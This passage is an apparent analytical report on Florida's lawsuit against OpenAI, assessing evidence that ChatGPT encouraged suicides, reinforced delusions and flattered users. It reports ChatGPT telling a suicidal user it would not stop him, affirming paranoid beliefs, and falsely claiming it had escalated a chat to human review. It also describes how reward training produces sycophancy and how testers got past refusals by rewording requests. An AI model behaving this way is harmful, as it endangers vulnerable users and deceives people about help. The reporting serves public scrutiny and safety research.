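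In Florida's separate criminal investigation of OpenAI, prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, according to The Capitolist. Any materials from August 2025 should show whether reviewers ever saw conversations about suicide and what OpenAI told them to do.

### Why Uthmeier chose Enneking

Three days after filing the lawsuit, Uthmeier posted Enneking's photograph on X and called him "one of the reasons we are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman". He did not say in the post why he had picked Enneking over the others.

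The most likely reason is that Enneking was a Floridian. Adam Raine lived in California and Shamblin in Texas, and the state calls Nelson a Texan. In its press release, Uthmeier's office presents the case as being about "Harms to Floridians". Daily Citizen reports that Uthmeier told CNN Florida was seeing "countless cases" in which ChatGPT helped people hurt themselves or others. Enneking is the only Floridian among the people whose suicides Uthmeier's lawyers attribute to ChatGPT's encouragement.

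That makes it odd that the complaint omits his home state. An amended version could add it in one sentence.

Enneking is a less obvious choice because he was 26, so a ban on minors, parental controls or age checks would not have affected him. Having a person who reads such messages and can act on them, which his own question was about, might have helped him, but the state has not specifically asked the court for that.

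### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin died in Texas on July 25, 2025, at age 23. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and had finished a master's degree in business at Texas A&M University two months earlier. Florida's lawyers took their account of him from CNN, although his parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, had filed their own detailed complaint.

The state alleges that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he had the means to kill himself, had left a note, and was preparing for his last moments. ChatGPT answered, "I'm not here to stop you." It also described his calm as clarity and told him he was ready. Its last message was a farewell that praised him.

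These quotations are better supported than most of the others in the complaint because journalists saw the chats themselves. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from the hours before his death, according to its report republished by the television station KTVZ. It also looked at thousands of earlier messages, according to The Express Tribune's *Families sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT drove users to suicide* (2025). CNN found that ChatGPT mostly responded to his statements about dying with affirmations.

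Florida's lawyers say that the farewell came before he died, but this is less certain than it looks. CNN calls it the final message sent to his phone, which leaves open whether he read it. The earlier replies are more important because there was still time for a different kind of answer. CNN reports that he died about two hours after ChatGPT told him he was ready.

Florida's lawyers also leave out the crisis referral. ChatGPT sent Shamblin a suicide hotline number, but only after about four and a half hours of conversation, according to KTVZ. California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions* reports that, according to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned the hotline once in the last four hours and told him "I love you" five times. The accounts describe the timing differently, but in both the referral came late and was a tiny part of the conversation. Including it would have done little to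 weaken the state's case, because a hotline number sent after hours of encouragement is poor evidence that the safeguards worked.

### How Shamblin's use of ChatGPT changed

Shamblin's parents blame a change in the product. They say that his casual conversations about recipes and coursework became intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, as PolitiFact summarizes their account. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the parents' lawyers filed, follows the change through his chats:

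- In October 2023 he started using ChatGPT for computer science homework. When he asked it in November how it was going, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings.
- In January 2024 he told it that he struggled with overthinking and had put off finding a therapist. ChatGPT encouraged him to see one and suggested what he could say.
- By December 2024 it was greeting him in slang and by a nickname, and its memory feature was storing details about him.
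- In May 2025 he confided that he might have a distorted view of his own body. ChatGPT invited him to send a photograph, praised his physique at length and told him it was proud of him.
- In July 2025 he wrote that over the past month he had "interacted more with ai than people", and that he was using AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night.

The first and last of these differ sharply, but GPT-4o does not explain all of the difference. Shamblin's parents acknowledge that ChatGPT was already discussing personal matters with him in January 2024, more than three months before OpenAI released that model. The personal tone seems to have helped him then, since ChatGPT used it to steer him toward a therapist. Shamblin also wrote to ChatGPT in slang and had a nickname for it, so it may partly have been copying him. He wrote of "AI apps" in general, and his parents say he was spending unhealthy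 amounts of time on "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT", so OpenAI could argue that he spent some of those hours on other companies' chatbots.

His parents also allege that ChatGPT turned him against them. In a conversation that began on May 31, 2025, he said he had felt a flash of panic when his mother called about a job opening, and had wondered whether he had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that his body was remembering "the old tone, the judgment, the eggshells". His parents say that nothing in his chat history suggested such problems at home. They also quote affectionate messages they exchanged with him, including one from Mother's Day that month. Those messages can't prove that the family had no tensions. The claim about his chat history is stronger because anyone with the full transcript can check it. If it is correct, ChatGPT invented a history of parental criticism.

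As in Raine's case, OpenAI can point to a history of distress. Shamblin told his parents in August 2023, two months before his first chat, that he had once considered suicide in high school. By the end of 2024 he had anxiety and depression, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants, which he was apparently still taking when he died. He was ashamed of not having applied for jobs and told his family he was applying. His parents say that ChatGPT caused the decline and that medication could not work against such harm, but in that passage they offer no medical evidence for the claim about medication. His heavy use of ChatGPT and his depression seem to have grown over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the other.

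Whatever had made Shamblin suicidal, ChatGPT had clear and repeated notice of it for hours on his last night, and its replies mostly encouraged him. This allegation is narrower and easier to prove than his parents' claim that ChatGPT destroyed a healthy young man's life.

In an early response, OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections, according to KTVZ. The company did not explain in that statement ChatGPT's replies to Shamblin or why the chatbot had told Enneking that it would alert the authorities.

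### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in 2025 and then killed himself. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT had been confirming his paranoid beliefs about her. When he suspected her of poisoning him, it told him he was not crazy. It claimed to find symbols in a restaurant receipt that represented his mother and a demon. After she got annoyed with him for shutting off a printer, it told him she had reacted like someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

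The state cites no source for these allegations, though they resemble those in a lawsuit over the killing. According to Attack of the Fanboy, that suit alleges that ChatGPT also accepted his claim that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. The chatbot allegedly told him that people were watching him and terrified he would succeed, and that he had awakened it into consciousness. Adams had given her son a home and had never used ChatGPT.

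OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings and working to improve ChatGPT.

Soelberg's death is relevant to the suicide claims because the alleged fault is similar. The state says that in both situations ChatGPT agreed with a person whose judgment was failing, when a friend or relative would have argued. An agreeable chatbot can strengthen the belief that a mother is a spy or that life is not worth living. If the state can prove from Soelberg's chats that ChatGPT endorsed obviously false beliefs over a long period, it will have evidence of a general tendency, and OpenAI will find it harder to dismiss ChatGPT's replies to Enneking and Shamblin as isolated errors.

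But this does not establish that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The state does not allege that he told ChatGPT he planned to kill himself, or that ChatGPT urged him to. The closest the state comes is an exchange in which he brought up being with ChatGPT in the afterlife, and ChatGPT promised to stay with him. A careful person might have heard a warning in his remark. But he had also just killed his mother when he died, and her death could itself have been a reason for his suicide. The few lines the state quotes are not enough to separate these causes.

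Counting the case as a suicide would also leave out its main victim, Adams. She did not choose to use ChatGPT, and she did not see any warning OpenAI might have shown its users. Her death raises the question of what the company owes to people around a user, which does not arise in the same way for Enneking or Shamblin.

### Sam Nelson

Nelson, whom the state calls a "Texas teen", died in 2025 after combining a supplement with a prescription anti-anxiety drug. The state alleges that ChatGPT had told him the combination was safe and that, when he asked about mixing the two, it never suggested that doing so could kill him. It also alleges that over many conversations ChatGPT gave him personalized tips on getting a stronger high and pushed larger and more dangerous amounts and combinations.

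The state attributes part of this account to a lawsuit by Nelson's parents but cites a news article about the lawsuit, so its version is two steps removed from the chats. The state also presents the central claim, that ChatGPT advised him the combination was safe, as fact.

The state's paragraph describes Nelson as a young man who wanted to get high, asked whether he could do so safely, and got a wrong answer. Nothing in it suggests that he wanted to die, and the state does not call his death a suicide. The complaint puts the case in a passage about bad medical advice, right after a study of how often people who consult chatbots misjudge their symptoms. Counting every death in the complaint as a suicide would therefore be wrong.

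The case is still relevant to the suicide claims, partly because it is simpler. If ChatGPT told Nelson that the drug combination was safe, and he took it for that reason, the false answer led fairly directly to his death. In a suicide case, OpenAI can argue that the user already intended to die and might have done so anyway, as it has argued about Raine. It could not argue this about Nelson, but it could question whether he understood the risks or would have taken the drugs regardless.

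The two kinds of case also call for different safeguards. To protect Nelson, ChatGPT needed to get a fact right or decline to advise him on recreational drug use. That would not have been enough for Shamblin, who did not mistakenly believe his plan was safe. He needed ChatGPT to recognize the danger, stop encouraging him and direct him to help much sooner.

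## Which chatbot behaviors does the state blame?

Florida blames ChatGPT for flattering and agreeing with users, remembering what they confide, talking like a person, keeping conversations going, and failing to stop or bring in a human when someone is in danger. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people "hooked into conversations by any means, regardless of truth", because longer use brings in subscriptions and training data.

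There is good evidence that ChatGPT behaved in these ways in 2025, and OpenAI has admitted part of it. The evidence about motive is more mixed, but it suggests that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to win approval and repeat visits, and released a sycophantic version despite doubts among its own testers. That is damaging, but it doesn't show a plan to trap people. The state also relies on an admission about an update that OpenAI withdrew within days, and none of the suicides in the complaint happened while that update was live.

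### How flattery gets into a chatbot

A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone telling it to flatter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains new versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that can already predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

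User approval is a risky training signal because people often prefer replies that agree with them. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models exploit the quirks of their human raters, so their responses look better without being better.

In a suicidal crisis, the reply a person likes most may be the most dangerous. A good counselor tells a desperate person that the pain is understandable without agreeing that death is the answer. Acknowledging the pain and agreeing with suicide can both sound warm, and training a model too heavily on approval does little to teach it the difference.

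The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations as evidence of sycophancy. In those conversations, ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This evidence is weak because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions. OpenAI's own account of an April 2025 update is much stronger evidence.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The company said that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That addition, together with other changes, seems to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

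OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version, known internally as HH, won partly because test users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

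Florida's lawyers quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and they apply this to the model in general. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the sentence is about the April update only. The dates don't fit the state's cases well:

| Dates in 2025 | GPT-4o version in general use | Cases in the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until late March | Earlier versions | Most of Adam Raine's seven months of regular use |
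| Late March to April 24 | The March update, known as GG | Raine's last weeks |
| April 25 to 28 | The April update, HH | No suicide |
| From April 29 | GG again | Allan Brooks's chats in May, Zane Shamblin's death in July |

The state could repair the argument by pointing out that Brooks and Shamblin seem to have used GG, a version that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already criticized. He had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. This point helps less with Raine, whose parents say that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him in January, before either update.

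Paragraph 169 of the complaint lists people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect": Raine, Joshua Enneking, Sam Nelson, Brooks and Jesse Van Rootselaar, who the state says killed nine people in Canada. Shamblin's parents also blame GPT-4o in their lawsuit, but the list omits him, probably because the state relied on CNN instead of that lawsuit.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, survived a three-week delusion and is now suing OpenAI himself. Florida took its account of him from the Toronto Life article *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). On May 6, 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. Within 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil". Nine days later, he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them that he had broken modern encryption.

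Brooks had doubts throughout and questioned ChatGPT more than 50 times, according to CP24 (2025). He told the broadcaster that each request for a reality check drew him in further. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Brooks wrote about 90,000 of them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*, so ChatGPT wrote more than nine-tenths of the text.

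Florida leaves out how Brooks stopped believing his theory. He had earlier described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which also praised it. On May 24 he opened a new Gemini chat and presented the theory as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that he was right at close to zero. This suggests that the wording of a question and the conversation before it can determine whether a chatbot answers accurately. Gemini's earlier praise also helps OpenAI a little, because it shows that a competitor's product had flattered him too.

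The state's main numbers come from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's logs. The state alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of "their communications" and flattered him in 91%. Milton specifies that the figures cover one conversation of more than 200 messages and measure unwavering agreement and praise for being unique. Futurism reported that Adler got them from automatic classifiers that OpenAI had built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

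The percentages are striking, but they have no baseline, so a reader can't tell how often the same software would find agreement in an ordinary chat about cooking, or how Brooks's other conversations would have scored. Adler's more important point is that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but he told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

### Eugene Torres

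Florida's lawsuit devotes one paragraph to Torres, a New York accountant. ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that he was one of a group of souls placed in a false world to wake others up. When he asked whether he could fly if he completely believed he could, ChatGPT allegedly told him he would not fall.

*Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025), a summary of the New York Times report that the state cites, adds that ChatGPT reportedly encouraged him to stop taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, which he did. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* dates the episode to May 2025, after weeks of conversation, so some of his chats may have overlapped with the withdrawn update. According to the same article, the delusion lifted when he asked follow-up questions. Brooks had also asked many follow-up questions, but he received only reassurance.

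Nothing in the state's account suggests that Torres wanted to die, but acting on the answer could have killed him. A safeguard that screens for statements of suicidal intent could easily have missed the exchange. ChatGPT needed to reject a false belief to protect him, and sycophancy makes that less likely.

The state does not allege that Brooks was suicidal either. Their cases are evidence of how ChatGPT treated people who were losing touch with reality, and a court would need further reason to conclude that it treated suicidal people the same way. The chats quoted by the Raine and Shamblin families are more direct evidence of how it treated suicidal people.

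### What the memory feature adds

A chatbot bases its reply on the text it receives, and the memory feature adds stored details to that text. The state says OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024, turned it on by default, and used it to simulate a personal connection. Milton reports that an April 2025 upgrade let ChatGPT draw on much more of a user's past chats.

If a user is depressed, this could carry despair from one bad night into later conversations about other things. It could also make ChatGPT seem to know the user better than anyone else does, as it claimed to know Raine. Brooks told ChatGPT that he had always felt destined for something greater. According to Canadian Lawyer, his own lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT used stored memories to ask follow-up questions that kept him engaged.

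OpenAI has conceded that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Memory could also protect people if a suicidal statement in one conversation made ChatGPT more careful in later ones. But OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, that it was still researching how to make its safeguards work across several conversations. ChatGPT could therefore remember personal details without reliably acting on an earlier warning. Florida's lawyers don't make this argument, although it is stronger than their complaint that memory makes ChatGPT seem personal. Almost a year after Brooks's chats, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update for risks that emerge over time.

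### Human-like speech and endless follow-ups

The state objects to ChatGPT saying "I", imitating emotion and calling itself a friend, because this encourages people to confide in it. To show how convincing ChatGPT can be, the state cites an experiment in which people mistook GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they correctly identified the actual human. The state says Raine, Enneking and Brooks used GPT-4o, a different model.

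Using the first person is probably the least harmful of these features. A chatbot can say "I" and still make clear that it is a computer program, as ChatGPT did with Shamblin in 2023. Claims to have an inner life are more worrying. When Brooks asked his chatbot, which he had named Lawrence, whether it was self-aware, it said it was closer to sentience with him than it had ever been. Someone who believes a chatbot is a devoted friend may feel less need to confide in a human friend.

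Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an OpenAI team worked for years to make ChatGPT sound like a warm friend instead of a cautious robot. They also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this does not show that ChatGPT caused the harm, because lonely people may use it more. The more human-like voice mode made no difference to outcomes, which is evidence against the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot is always more dangerous. However, that finding concerns spoken voice, and the people in the complaint mostly typed.

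ChatGPT also tends to end its replies with a question or an offer. It asked Brooks if he wanted to write a thesis and, separately, if he wanted to name his theory. This habit is useful when someone is planning a trip, but in a crisis each offer gives the person a reason to stay with the chatbot instead of calling someone. The offer itself can also be harmful, as when ChatGPT offered to help Raine with a letter to his parents.

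Jared Moore, a researcher quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), traces this habit to an attempt to build better assistants. He argues that chatbots prolong conversations because they defer to the user, and that they have no way to slow down a conversation that is spiraling. If he is right, a chatbot that stayed in the conversation and kept steering the user toward a real person would be safer than one that simply ended the chat, which a suicidal person might experience as another rejection.

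The state says that OpenAI profits from long conversations, and its best example is again Brooks. ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid plan to continue his work, and he bought one immediately. There is no evidence that OpenAI programmed this sales pitch, and ChatGPT made up much else in those weeks. Brooks paid a flat fee, so OpenAI earned no more from ten hours of chat a day than it would have from ten minutes. Profit is a more plausible motive for attracting and keeping subscribers than for prolonging a particular chat.

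### Nobody to hand over to

When Brooks realized that his theory was false, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later that the chat had been marked for human review, according to Nolan. Neither statement was true. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left the company, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

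This makes it considerably more likely that ChatGPT also invented the alert to the authorities that it described to Enneking. The false claims may be a form of sycophancy, because people who plead for help most want to hear that it is on its way. Florida's lawyers write five paragraphs about Brooks but leave this out, although it is in the Toronto Life article they cite.

OpenAI's support staff did not make up for what ChatGPT lacked. Brooks wrote to them and described the psychological harm in detail. Adler found that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice about personalization settings, though Milton quotes one that acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

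Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. If so, a user in danger depended almost entirely on how ChatGPT replied.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

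OpenAI did not give a technical reason in that post, but several are likely. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, and hundreds of earlier messages provide a strong pattern to continue. If ChatGPT has agreed with someone for hours, another agreeable reply fits that pattern, which can work against its safety training. A model trained mostly on short exchanges would also be less prepared for long ones.

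OpenAI also uses classifiers that are meant to block harmful replies, but it said they sometimes underestimate the severity of content. A classifier that checks only a few messages at a time could miss a danger that is obvious from the whole conversation.

Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a vulnerable person's beliefs, the person states them with more conviction, and the chatbot agrees again. Their computer simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

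Tests of actual chatbots point the same way:

- McGill University describes a study that put eight models through 16 delusional scenarios of 12 turns each. In one of them, Gemini wished the simulated user well when the user's plan should have raised the alarm.
- Clegg, in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, reports that in a simulation study all the models sometimes failed to challenge delusions, to varying extents.
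- In a test of several companies' chatbots reported by 404 Media, Grok and Gemini did worst, and Grok responded enthusiastically when the simulated user raised suicide.
- *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 20-turn conversations to compare the apps that people actually use with the programming interfaces that researchers usually test. Its premise is that safety tests may miss what ordinary users experience.

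These studies make the state's general theory more credible, but their conversations of 12 or 20 turns are much shorter than Brooks's 300 hours. Most also concern delusions, and their users are simulated. Columbia Magazine reports that researchers see no reason to think chatbot use alone causes psychosis. Their work fits better with the view that a chatbot can worsen an existing vulnerability.

Conversation length doesn't fully explain the failures either, because safeguards can also fail on the first message. Milton describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4o properly challenged a delusional statement only 45% of the time. In another test, a user mentioned losing a job and asked a question that hinted at suicide. GPT-4o offered sympathy and then supplied the information. Shamblin's case also doesn't match OpenAI's example well, because the hotline number came after hours of encouragement, not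 before.

Officials in other states share Florida's concern about sycophancy. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Moore et al., 2026).

### The week of testing before GPT-4o

The state alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so it could release GPT-4o in May 2024, a day ahead of Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Brooks makes a similar claim about rushed testing in his suit, according to Tech Justice Law.

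The compressed schedule seems fairly well supported. Milton reports that OpenAI had spent six months testing the previous model, and the state quotes OpenAI's preparedness team admitting that the process was "squeezed". OpenAI replied in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The claim about Altman is harder to check because the only footnote in that paragraph follows an employee's remark that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

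Even if all of this is true, the missing weeks may have had little to do with suicide. The state itself says the preparedness team evaluates "catastrophic risks", and OpenAI gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. With another month, the team might have learned more about whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon without learning anything about how it would talk to a depressed teenager.

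When OpenAI described its release process in May 2025, it listed tests of answers about suicide separately. It's unclear from that description which of these tests it ran a year earlier, or whether it shortened them. It's also unclear whether they would have caught the problem. A test with one question and one graded answer can't detect a failure that appears after several hours, and OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

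OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch, so Raine and Brooks used later versions than the one tested that week. The state would do better to ask what OpenAI tested before each update. It could also cite Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Around 2020, Krueger tested the company's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance.

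### Did OpenAI mean to hook its users?

Florida's lawyers call sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate people into ever deeper conversations. They cite no internal document or employee to support that claim. OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

OpenAI's denial omits the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly, which had become an important measure by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company looks at whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from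 January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The phrase sounds terrible, but a few words from a strategy paper don't prove what the engineers were trying to build.

Other facts don't fit the state's theory well. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy. The company withdrew the April update within days and published an unflattering account of what had gone wrong, months before the Raines sued. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with a model that validated users less, even though some users complained that they had lost a friend.

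OpenAI's explanation that the error was unintended is therefore mostly convincing for the April update, but it does not cover the next three months. In March, Altman and other executives had received many strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. By the end of April, Altman had publicly called recent versions too sycophantic. On May 2, OpenAI wrote that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Yet it kept the March version as the default, and Brooks's delusion and Shamblin's death followed. Florida's lawyers mention neither the March version nor the May 2 post, although both would support their gross negligence count better than the claim that OpenAI set out to manipulate people.

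## How strong is the research the state cites on minors?

The research gives good support to Florida's claim that in 2025 ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous answers to people posing as suicidal teenagers. The evidence that ChatGPT makes minors dependent on it is much weaker, and none of the main studies tracked suicides or suicide attempts.

In paragraphs 69 to 86 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites about a dozen studies, articles and expert comments, but its argument relies mostly on six studies. Only one of the six is about minors using ChatGPT and no other chatbot, and those minors were fictional. The others concern adults, a mix of chatbots, or companion apps such as Character.AI, where users befriend or role-play with artificial characters. The state's lawyers often apply findings about other products to ChatGPT by adding "like ChatGPT" or "such as ChatGPT".

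### Three invented 13-year-olds

The most relevant study is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds, including a depressed girl with suicidal ideation. They had 20 prepared prompts for each child and up to two hours to work through them. ChatGPT gave the girl harmful advice about self-injury within two minutes, a suicide plan after 65 minutes and goodbye notes after 72.

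The researchers were trying to get harmful answers. When ChatGPT refused, they told it the request was for a friend or a presentation, and they accepted its offers to continue when they thought something harmful might follow. A real teenager could do the same, and Adam Raine once got past a warning in a similar way. Still, the timings show what ChatGPT could be led to do, which may be very different from what usually happens when a 13-year-old uses it.

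The group then sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface. It classed 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behavior. This included 176 of the 400 answers on suicide and self-harm (44%). Nearly half of the 638 harmful answers also suggested a way to continue the conversation. One researcher labeled the answers, another checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

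The group chose these prompts because they were dangerous, so the percentages don't show how often teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT go wrong. But the large test may understate the problem in the app. GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of the 60 prompts through the programming interface and to 45 in the app. The group suspects that hidden instructions in the app made ChatGPT more compliant, though the researchers' persistence in the app conversations could also explain the difference.

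Florida's lawyers use none of these numbers. They rely on an Associated Press story published by PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), and repeat the reaction of the group's chief executive that "there are no guardrails". That is wrong by his own group's count, in which 224 of the 400 answers on suicide and self-harm were not harmful, so ChatGPT had guardrails, though they often failed. The lawyers also write that a "typical conversation" began with a brief warning and went on to detailed, dangerous plans. The reporters were describing the test conversations they had reviewed, but a reader of the complaint could easily think they meant ordinary use.

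Despite these problems, this is the best study the state cites. It tested GPT-4o, the model Raine used, about three months after he died, and found some of the failures his parents allege.

### Ten chatbots and six bad ideas

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a smaller test. Clark, a Boston University psychiatrist, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked 10 chatbots to approve six harmful or unwise plans. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini, companion apps and products sold as therapy. Clark reports that they endorsed the plans 19 times out of 60, but his totals for the individual chatbots add up to 20.

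Florida's lawyers report that the chatbots supported a wish to join "AI friends" in eternity "30% of the time". This means that three of the 10 chatbots agreed in one conversation each, though the percentage could be mistaken for a rate measured over many conversations. The lawyers also don't explain that the phrase was a euphemism for suicide, or that Clark was unsure whether the three chatbots had understood it. Missing the meaning is a serious failure, because a suicidal teenager may speak indirectly, but it calls for a different fix than knowingly encouraging suicide does.

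ChatGPT was among the better performers, endorsing one of six plans, while Nomi, a companion app, endorsed five. The plan ChatGPT endorsed was probably a depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, since nine of the 10 chatbots endorsed that one. This would still help the state, because isolation could be dangerous for a depressed teenager, and Raine's parents say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

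The complaint leaves out the result most favorable to OpenAI. Clark found that every chatbot responded clearly and firmly when the supposed teenager spoke explicitly of self-harm. But his conversations lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so they could not show whether the chatbots would respond the same way after months of use.

### What the 13% figure means

Florida cites a statistic that 13% of teenagers who use AI chatbots have been exposed to suicidal messages. It comes from a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, summarized in Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. About 2,090 of them had used a chatbot, so 13% would be roughly 270 teenagers.

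Florida's wording is milder than the university's, which refers to chatbots that *encouraged* self-harm or suicidal thoughts. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) estimates that 13% to 15% of users saw messages promoting self-harm or suicide. If that is close to the true figure, the problem is large.

The researchers relied on what teenagers remembered and did not check it against their chats. Some teenagers might have counted a line from a role-play character or a clumsy answer to a question about a novel. The published summary doesn't break the results down by product, and Gallagher describes the chatbots in the survey as "AI Companions". The survey also cannot show whether a message made a teenager feel suicidal or the teenager was already suicidal and had raised the subject.

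Some of the other answers look high too. In the Florida Atlantic survey, 49.2% of chatbot users, or about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of people aged 12 to 21 conducted in November 2025, found that 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. The questions and ages differ, so both surveys may be right. But teenagers sometimes give joke answers, which distort the figures for rare experiences most. Boys and 13-year-olds reported more harm than others, as did heterosexual teenagers, which the Florida Atlantic researchers found counterintuitive.

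The Common Sense Media survey that Florida cites covers teenagers' use of AI, not suicide. The state reports that 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship at least once and that one in three use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which relies on the same survey, says the one in three refers only to teenagers who use AI companions. If so, the figure for all teenagers is closer to one in four.

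The survey's definition of "AI companion" centered on digital friends such as those on Character.AI but could extend to ChatGPT. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites researcher Jacqueline Nesi's warning that the numbers may be slightly inflated if teenagers thought the questions covered any chatbot. A student who had used ChatGPT only for algebra might then have been counted as a companion user. The institute also reports that 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, a finding that Florida omits.

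### Dependence

Florida relies on two studies to argue that chatbots foster dependence, and neither looked at teenagers using ChatGPT.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 318 posts on a Reddit forum about Character.AI by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. Many said they had turned to the app for comfort or creative play and then struggled to stop. The researchers found all six features of a common model of behavioral addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of their lives. Some teenagers reported lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships.

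The state's lawyers describe these findings fairly but attribute them to the use of "AI chatbots like ChatGPT". The Drexel University press release that the state cites, *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, gives Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples of the programs at issue. The researchers used an OpenAI model only to help identify which posts came from teenagers.

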